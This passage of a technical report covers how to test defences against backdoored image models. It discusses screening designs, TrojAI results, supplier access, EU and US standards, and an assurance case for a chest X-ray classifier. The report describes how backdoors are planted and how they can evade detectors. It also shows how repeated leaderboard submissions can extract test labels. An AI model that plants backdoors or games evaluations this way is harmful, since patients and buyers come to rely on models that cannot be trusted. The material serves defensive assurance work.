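The plan below uses 394 runs instead of 3,600, and 154 runs on ImageNet-1K instead of 1,200. It assumes that four defences remain after the first two steps.

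| Step | Runs | What the saving gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen 15 defences on CIFAR-100, with 16 runs each | 240 | Evidence about larger images and more classes |
| 2. Try every defence on one backdoored and one clean ImageNet-1K model | 30 | Any measure of how much results vary |
| 3. Give four defences 16 runs each on ImageNet-1K | 64 | Most combinations of attack, network and poisoning rate |
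| 4. Run the two best defences ten times each in three deciding cases | 60 | Precision in all other cases |

Step 2 includes the defences that failed step 1, because a failure on a small dataset can be misleading, as it was with Metasift. The tester should drop a defence only if it fails both steps, or if it can't finish on ImageNet-1K within the claim's time and memory limits.

#### Varying several factors at once

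The 16 runs in step 1 could follow this arrangement, which statisticians call a Latin square:

| Network | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | AdvDoor |
| VGG-19 | Blended | WaNet | AdvDoor | BadNets |
| DenseNet-121 | WaNet | AdvDoor | BadNets | Blended |
| ViT-B/16 | AdvDoor | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |

Each attack appears once with every network and once at every poisoning rate, so the tester can compare the attacks' averages fairly with 16 runs instead of the 64 needed for every combination. Narcissus needs separate runs because it can't reach the higher rates. On ImageNet-1K, the tester would have to replace AdvDoor, which barely worked there.

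The drawback is that the square can't separate the effect of an attack from the effect of a particular combination. If a defence fails only against BadNets on DenseNet-121 at 5%, the tester needs more runs to find out why. Such combinations matter, since Trap and Replace worked much better on DenseNet-121 than on ViT-B/16.

TrojAI's pools also varied many settings at once, so Reese and colleagues could estimate the influence of each one. For each of the 14 best detectors in the February 2021 round, they trained a decision tree to predict when the detector would be right, then measured how much each setting contributed to the prediction. The network type shifted detection accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average, while the share of training images with the trigger shifted it by about 8. For detectors like these, varying this share would have been more useful than adding network types.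 It is unclear whether a higher share makes detection easier or harder, because Reese and colleagues describe higher shares as harder to detect in one place and lower shares as harder in another.

Uneven sampling limits this kind of analysis. The testers had not controlled how often fog and rain appeared in the images, and too few models had high fog or rain frequencies to show the weather's effect. Reese and colleagues suggest using the gaps in a pool of models to decide which ones to train next.

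#### Finding the deciding cases

When two detectors examine the same models, only the models on which they disagree help to show which is better. If they disagree on six models and one detector is right every time, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 3% of the time. With five disagreements, the figure is about 6%. Adding easy models that both detectors classify correctly doesn't help, so the remaining budget is better spent on the kinds of attack on which they disagree.

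Tests with results close to a limit in the claim are also worth repeating. If a repair leaves ASR 1.8 points above the clean model's and the limit is 2, a single run isn't enough to tell whether the claim holds. More runs are unlikely to change the conclusion if the difference is 40 points.

The hardest cases aren't a random sample, so their average doesn't estimate how often the defence would fail across the whole population. The tester should report them separately from the random sample.

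#### Reusing public models

Using public models can save most of the training cost. Wu and colleagues provide a collection of trained models and results for 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers 28,235 models left over from TrojAI, more than half of them from a single round on text, with a warning that they may be poorly trained and should not be considered high quality. A tester should check each model's accuracy and ASR before using it.

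Evaluators can also use rejected models to study questions that they can't study with the official pool. Reese and colleagues used some rejected models from two language-model rounds to test whether detectors could find backdoors with a low ASR. In one round, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In the other, at least one detector with a perfect official score fell to about chance, although that test had only 12 low-ASR models.

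The main disadvantage of a public pool is that developers may have tuned their detectors on it. It may also lack recent attacks and the buyer's type of network. A public pool is still useful for screening, but the final test needs some new models.

### Missing code and too little memory

About 80% of the papers surveyed by Abad and colleagues share their code, so a tester would have to reimplement roughly one defence in five. Abad and colleagues chose methods partly for how easy they were to run, as did Wu and colleagues, who left out methods with too many settings or results that varied too much between runs. Their comparisons may therefore make defences in general look more dependable than they are.

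A tester who reimplements a defence should first reproduce one of its published results. If the attempt fails and the defence's designers can't help, the tester should list the defence as untested, because the error may be in the new code.

A defence may need too much memory to run, even when its code works. A method that compares every training image with every other and stores each result in four bytes would need about 6.6 terabytes for the 1.28 million images in ImageNet-1K. Comparing images only within their own class would take about 7 megabytes for a class of 1,280. But at a poisoning rate of 5%, the target class could grow to about 65,000 images and need 17 gigabytes. This shortcut also misses any pattern that spans several classes, so the tester should report it as a modified version of the defence.

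### When a supplier withholds the model or its data

A supplier may let buyers send images to a model without giving them its weights, which rules out detectors that read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that sending more images doesn't make up for the missing weights.

One compromise is to run the detector on the supplier's computers. TrojAI's sealed containers show that a detector can work without its developers present or a network connection, so the weights need not leave the building. But a dishonest supplier could present a clean model for the test and deliver a different one. To detect this, an independent laboratory could run the test and record a cryptographic hash of the model file, which the buyer compares with the hash of the delivered file. If the model stays on the supplier's servers, the buyer can only compare outputs, which is weaker evidence because a backdoored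 copy can behave identically to the clean model on ordinary images.

Some detectors need reference models trained in the same way as the suspect one, and if the supplier withholds its training data, only the supplier can train them. If that data is poisoned, the supposedly clean reference models will have the backdoor too. The laboratory would have to inspect the data on site or use a detector that doesn't need reference models.

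Mystery shopping doesn't require the supplier's data, but it tests the supplier rather than the model the buyer received. Berta and colleagues estimate that it costs about 100 times as much as training one model. The authority pays this once and can reuse the detection threshold as long as the test task stays secret. The paper also suggests hiring subcontractors to hide who the customer is.

### What repeated submissions reveal

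A test also gradually loses its secrecy when developers can submit detectors to it repeatedly. Suppose a test has 100 models, and twice a day for a month a team submits a new version of a detector that guesses at random. Each version gets about 50 right on average, but the best of the 60 will typically get 61 or 62 right. On 100 new models, that version would again get about 50 right.

A team can learn even more from a detailed score. If the test reports cross-entropy, the team can answer 0.5 for every model except one and tell from the score whether that model has a backdoor. By repeating this for each model, the team could learn every label without seeing the models.

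Testers can limit submissions, round the published scores and keep a holdout set for the end, as TrojAI did, but training the models for a holdout set takes a lot of compute. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues used a holdout set of 288 models, as many as in the test set. Training that many models at 5 to 10 hours each takes one A100 two to four months. If the tester reports holdout scores after every submission, teams can tune to the holdout models as well, and the next test will need a new set.

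## Turning the results into evidence for safety and security standards

The laws and published standards described below require or advise companies to manage the risk of poisoned data or tampered software. None of them sets a maximum ASR, and they leave companies to choose the tests and argue that the results are good enough.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, this includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components used in training (model poisoning). For the X-ray classifier, this duty falls on the vendor, not the hospital.

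The article contains no test or pass mark and doesn't mention backdoors or triggers. A vendor must state the system's accuracy, but not its ASR, in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

An evaluator can infer that Article 15 covers a backdoor planted by poisoning the vendor's data. Its wording fits some of the hospital's other threats less well. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a vendor that plants a backdoor in its own product isn't one. An attacker who edits a finished model's weights changes neither the training data nor a pretrained component, but if the attacker is an outsider, the general duty to resist tampering probably covers the edit.

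In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) also find shortcomings in these provisions and conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. If so, accuracy on ordinary images is insufficient evidence of either.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal amendments to the Act, postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

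- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and education.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the 2028 date applies to section A of Annex I. Cars are in section B, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

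The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. According to MedTech Europe, an industry association, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into the device regulations, but the Council succeeded in keeping both sets of rules. The Omnibus still allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements where other product laws give equivalent protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for the acts that will define these limits.

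The Commission has also proposed a reform that, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, would make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, but it is not yet law. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, so it has an interest in the outcome.

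### European standards

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a vendor that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Delays to these standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

The draft standard most relevant to backdoors is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The German standards institute, DIN (2026), accepted public comments on it until 15 July 2026. According to DIN's summary, the draft offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given security goal. These criteria could include a limit on attack success rate or a requirement to document a procedure, and a vendor would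 need very different evidence for each.

The first version of an AI standard may also leave known gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the two bodies can skip the final vote if the consultation is positive, in which case they would address any comments in the next version.

ETSI has already published a European standard on AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table lists the provisions that matter most for backdoors.

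| Topic | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Record where it came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Record the web address and the time of collection |
| Model files | Publish cryptographic hashes of components supplied to others | – |
| Models released by others | Re-run evaluations before using them | – |
| Security testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent testers |
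| Updates | Tell users before updating a model | Treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests |
| Operation | Log system and user actions | Check the logs for signs of poisoning, and be able to restore a known good state |

The standard has no numerical pass mark and doesn't mention backdoors by name. A companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity. One recommendation is that developers should check that a model's outputs don't give users "unintended influence over the system", which comes close to describing a backdoor test. A trigger gives an attacker that kind of influence, but evaluators have to infer this connection.

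A vendor could therefore run ordinary security tests without trying a trigger and still argue that it has met the testing requirement. The hospital would have to re-run evaluations on the model, but repeating the vendor's accuracy test wouldn't reveal a backdoor. The contract should name the required backdoor tests.

### US medical devices and road vehicles

In the United States, NIST's AI 100-2 report defines common terms for attacks on machine learning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under a law that includes cybersecurity requirements, and publishes guidance on how to meet them.

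For road vehicles, UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval in the countries that apply it. Carmakers often use ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity engineering, to help meet it. For safety, ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limitations of a system working as designed, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for a self-driving vehicle.

| Document | Binding? | Relevance to poisoned data or tampered models | Test or pass mark |
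|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | No | Defines backdoor poisoning and reviews defences | None |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes, for devices that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack | Requires reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and a list of software components | No ASR limit |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Recommends threat modelling and control of suppliers' software | Recommends kinds of security test, with no ASR limit |
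| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (2025) | No | Names data poisoning as a threat | No ASR limit |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where it applies | Requires carmakers to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers | Requires testing, with no ASR limit |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Covers analysis of attacks and the division of duties with suppliers | No ASR limit |
| ISO 21448 | No | Excludes deliberate attacks | The carmaker sets its own acceptance criteria |
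| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Covers the management of training data for safety | No ASR limit |
| UL 4600 | No | Calls for a safety case that includes machine learning | No ASR limit |

Whether a weakness belongs under ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434 can depend on how it arose. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians who carry backpacks. If it learned this by accident from unrepresentative data, the weakness is a natural trojan and belongs under ISO 21448. If a contractor planted the behaviour, it belongs under ISO/SAE 21434. The test result may be identical in both cases, so the carmaker should give it to its safety and security teams.

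### Why ASR is not a failure rate

Safety engineers often base their arguments on random failure rates. If a camera component fails once in 10 million hours, and 100,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year, the carmaker can expect about four failures a year. The failures will probably occur at different times and places, and a backup component can take over in most cases.

ASR can't replace that failure rate because it measures how often the attack works when the trigger is present. The number of failures in service also depends on how often the trigger appears, which the attacker decides. Suppose a repair leaves ASR 2 points above the clean model's rate. If nobody uses the trigger for years, the backdoor causes no failures in that time. If the attacker then puts stickers on 100 stop signs, each passed by 1,000 cars a day, the backdoor could cause about 2,000 misread signs a day. Cars running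 the same model share the weakness, so many would fail in the same period.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 87% of the time. An ASR of 2% could instead mean that the trigger always works on 2% of images, and an attacker with a copy of the model could find out which ones.

In a safety argument, the evaluator should therefore assume that the trigger will appear and examine what happens next. To prioritise attacks, the evaluator can estimate how hard each one is. ISO/SAE 21434 allows this kind of rating, based on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. The rating can change suddenly if someone publishes the attack code, so it needs regular review.

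Ordinary rates are still suitable for measuring the side effects of a defence. The hospital can estimate how many clean scans a filter will flag in a year, because no attacker chooses those scans.

### An assurance case for the chest X-ray classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds a safety case for machine learning in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The hospital didn't train the classifier, so the vendor has to supply most of the evidence for the data and training stages. AMLAS is designed for safety arguments, so the hospital also has to account for an attacker in its argument.

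This safety case covers a classifier that sorts the queue of scans, with a radiologist still reading every one. If the classifier misses a disease, it therefore causes a delay. If the hospital later lets the classifier dismiss scans without a radiologist, it will need a new safety case with stricter limits.

**Claim.** With invented numbers, the claim could read:

> This claim covers the tested model file and scans from our two X-ray machines. If a diseased patient's scan contains a trigger from our panel, the repaired model and filter together let it through as "normal" at most 2 percentage points more often than a clean model does. On scans without a trigger, they lower sensitivity by at most 1 percentage point, and the filter flags at most 3% of them.

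The threat is that someone at the vendor, at its labelling contractor or on the delivery route plants a backdoor that makes the model classify diseased scans as normal. The case leaves out attackers who control the hospital's computers, because they could change the results without a backdoor.

**Data records.** The vendor lists the source of every group of scans, the collection dates, who labelled them and any later changes. The hospital's doctors then recheck a random sample of the labels. If an attacker changed 1% of all the labels, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one changed label. If the attacker changed only 0.05%, the same chance requires a sample of about 6,000. The doctors may also mistake a changed label for an honest disagreement, and rechecking labels can't reveal a clean-label attack.

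If the delivered model file's hash matches the one the testing laboratory recorded, nobody changed the file after the test, but it could already have contained a backdoor when the laboratory tested it.

The laboratory measures how often the detector misses each attack on the panel and how often it flags clean models, then runs it on the file the vendor delivered. An alarm doesn't prove that the vendor is dishonest. The hospital should try any recovered trigger on its own scans and ask the vendor to explain the result before deciding whether to use the model.

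In the repair test, the laboratory repairs stand-in models with known backdoors, using only the number and type of scans that the hospital has. It then briefly retrains some of the repaired models to check whether the backdoor returns.

The limit on lost sensitivity allows few new misses. Suppose the test set has 500 diseased patients, and the repaired model misses one whom the original model detected. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such patients is 0.9%, just within the claimed limit. If there are two such patients, the bound rises to 1.3%, and the evidence no longer supports the claim.

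The laboratory tests the filter on the repaired models because a repair can change the responses that the filter relies on. The laboratory counts a triggered scan as a successful attack only if the filter passes the scan and the model classifies it as normal.

The detector and the filter may also fail on the same attacks, such as those that use a faint trigger covering the whole image. The laboratory should therefore run the complete set of defences on the same stand-in models and count the attacks that get through all of them, rather than multiply the separate error rates of the detector and the filter.

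Some doubt remains because the evidence doesn't cover triggers unlike those on the panel or backdoors that a skilled vendor has hidden from every efficient detector. The repair can't eliminate this doubt, since Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The hospital should name the person who accepts it. To limit the possible harm, the hospital can keep radiologists reading every scan and set a maximum waiting time for scans marked "normal".

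### What published papers usually leave out

A paper on a new defence usually aims to show that it beats earlier ones. The hospital needs to know whether the defence works well enough on one product, and the literature therefore lacks much of the evidence for the safety case.

| What the case needs | What papers usually report |
|---|---|
| Miss rate for each attack at a fixed threshold | ROC-AUC, or a detection rate on a small pool |
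| ASR on diseased patients, compared with a clean model | Average ASR, often without a clean model |
| Loss of sensitivity for each group of patients | Average accuracy, and sometimes not even that |
| Results with scans from the buyer's own machines | Results with images from the training dataset |
| Results for the compressed model in actual use | Results for the research model |
| A test by someone with no stake in the defence | A test by the defence's designers |

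Some of the missing measurements take much more effort than others. Researchers who already have the trained models can add a clean baseline or fix a threshold with little extra work. Testing on another hospital's scans requires a new agreement and perhaps months of preparation. Buyers could start by asking for the easier measurements.

Papers also rarely identify the exact model files behind their results. A hash for each file would let an independent laboratory check that it is testing the same model.

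### When to test again

If the hospital repairs version 1 of the vendor's model and then installs version 2, the new weights replace the repaired ones, and any backdoor in the original model may return. The hospital therefore has to repair version 2 as well and check the result.

ETSI recommends new security tests only after major updates. For backdoors, this depends too heavily on how "major" is defined, because editing a small number of weights can plant a backdoor without changing the model's accuracy or advertised features. It is safer to retest after any change to the weights and use the size of the change to decide how much of the evidence to replace.

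| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The weights, with the same architecture and training method | Detector, repair and filter tests on the new file; the existing stand-in models may still be suitable |
| The architecture or pretrained encoder | All the tests, with new stand-in models |
| Compression or the processor that runs the model | ASR, sensitivity and delay on the new version |
| An X-ray machine or the image-processing software | Trigger tests on processed scans, sensitivity and the filter's false alarms |
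| The threshold for calling a scan "normal" | Sensitivity and ASR at the new threshold |
| News of a new attack or a poisoned public dataset | A check of the data records, and tests with the new attack |

The hospital can detect a new file by its changed hash, although harmless edits to the file's description also change the hash. The vendor can avoid unnecessary retests by publishing a separate hash for the weights.

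Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Similarly, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's future changes in advance, along with the methods for checking them, through a predetermined change control plan. An attacker could use a planned update to deliver a backdoor, so vendors should include the backdoor tests in their plans for these updates.

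The hospital also needs to be able to return to an earlier version if a new one fails. ETSI recommends being able to restore a known good state, but an earlier version may contain the same backdoor. If the backdoor came from poisoned data, the vendor has to use its records to find every version trained on that data.

### Testing or control of the supply chain

People who favour control of the supply chain can argue that detectors are tested only against the attacks someone thought to include, whereas limiting who can change data, labels and weights works against any trigger. Good records also help after an attack. ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone reports that a website served poisoned images, a developer who recorded where and when it downloaded its data can check whether its model was trained on them.

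Reese and colleagues focused TrojAI on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and can see little or none of the training. They also consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pretrained models it relies on. Buyers also have reason to test models because a dishonest vendor can falsify its records, and even perfect records won't reveal a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues advise combining checks on data and model origins with filtering, monitoring and testing by a dedicated team or certification body.

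The weight each approach deserves depends on who might attack and what the buyer controls. The carmaker trains its own model, so it can act on its main threat directly. Suppose it has two contractors label the same 100,000 images without contact between them. If an attacker at one contractor changes 3,000 labels and honest errors cause another 2,000 disagreements, the carmaker's staff must check about 5,000 images. This would expose nearly all the changed labels, whatever the trigger, unless the attacker had help at the other contractor. Paying for the labels twice is probably a better use of money than a more elaborate detector.

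The hospital controls much less, and the vendor that writes the records may be the attacker. Testing should therefore count for more in its case, even though a skilled vendor could hide a backdoor from the tests. The hospital could reduce that risk by asking an independent laboratory to retrain the model from the vendor's recorded data, code and random numbers. If the training is exactly repeatable, which takes extra care on graphics processors, any difference in the weights would show that the delivered model didn't come from the recorded process. The laboratory would still have to inspect the data, the code and the source of the random numbers, because a backdoor planted through any of them would appear in both models.
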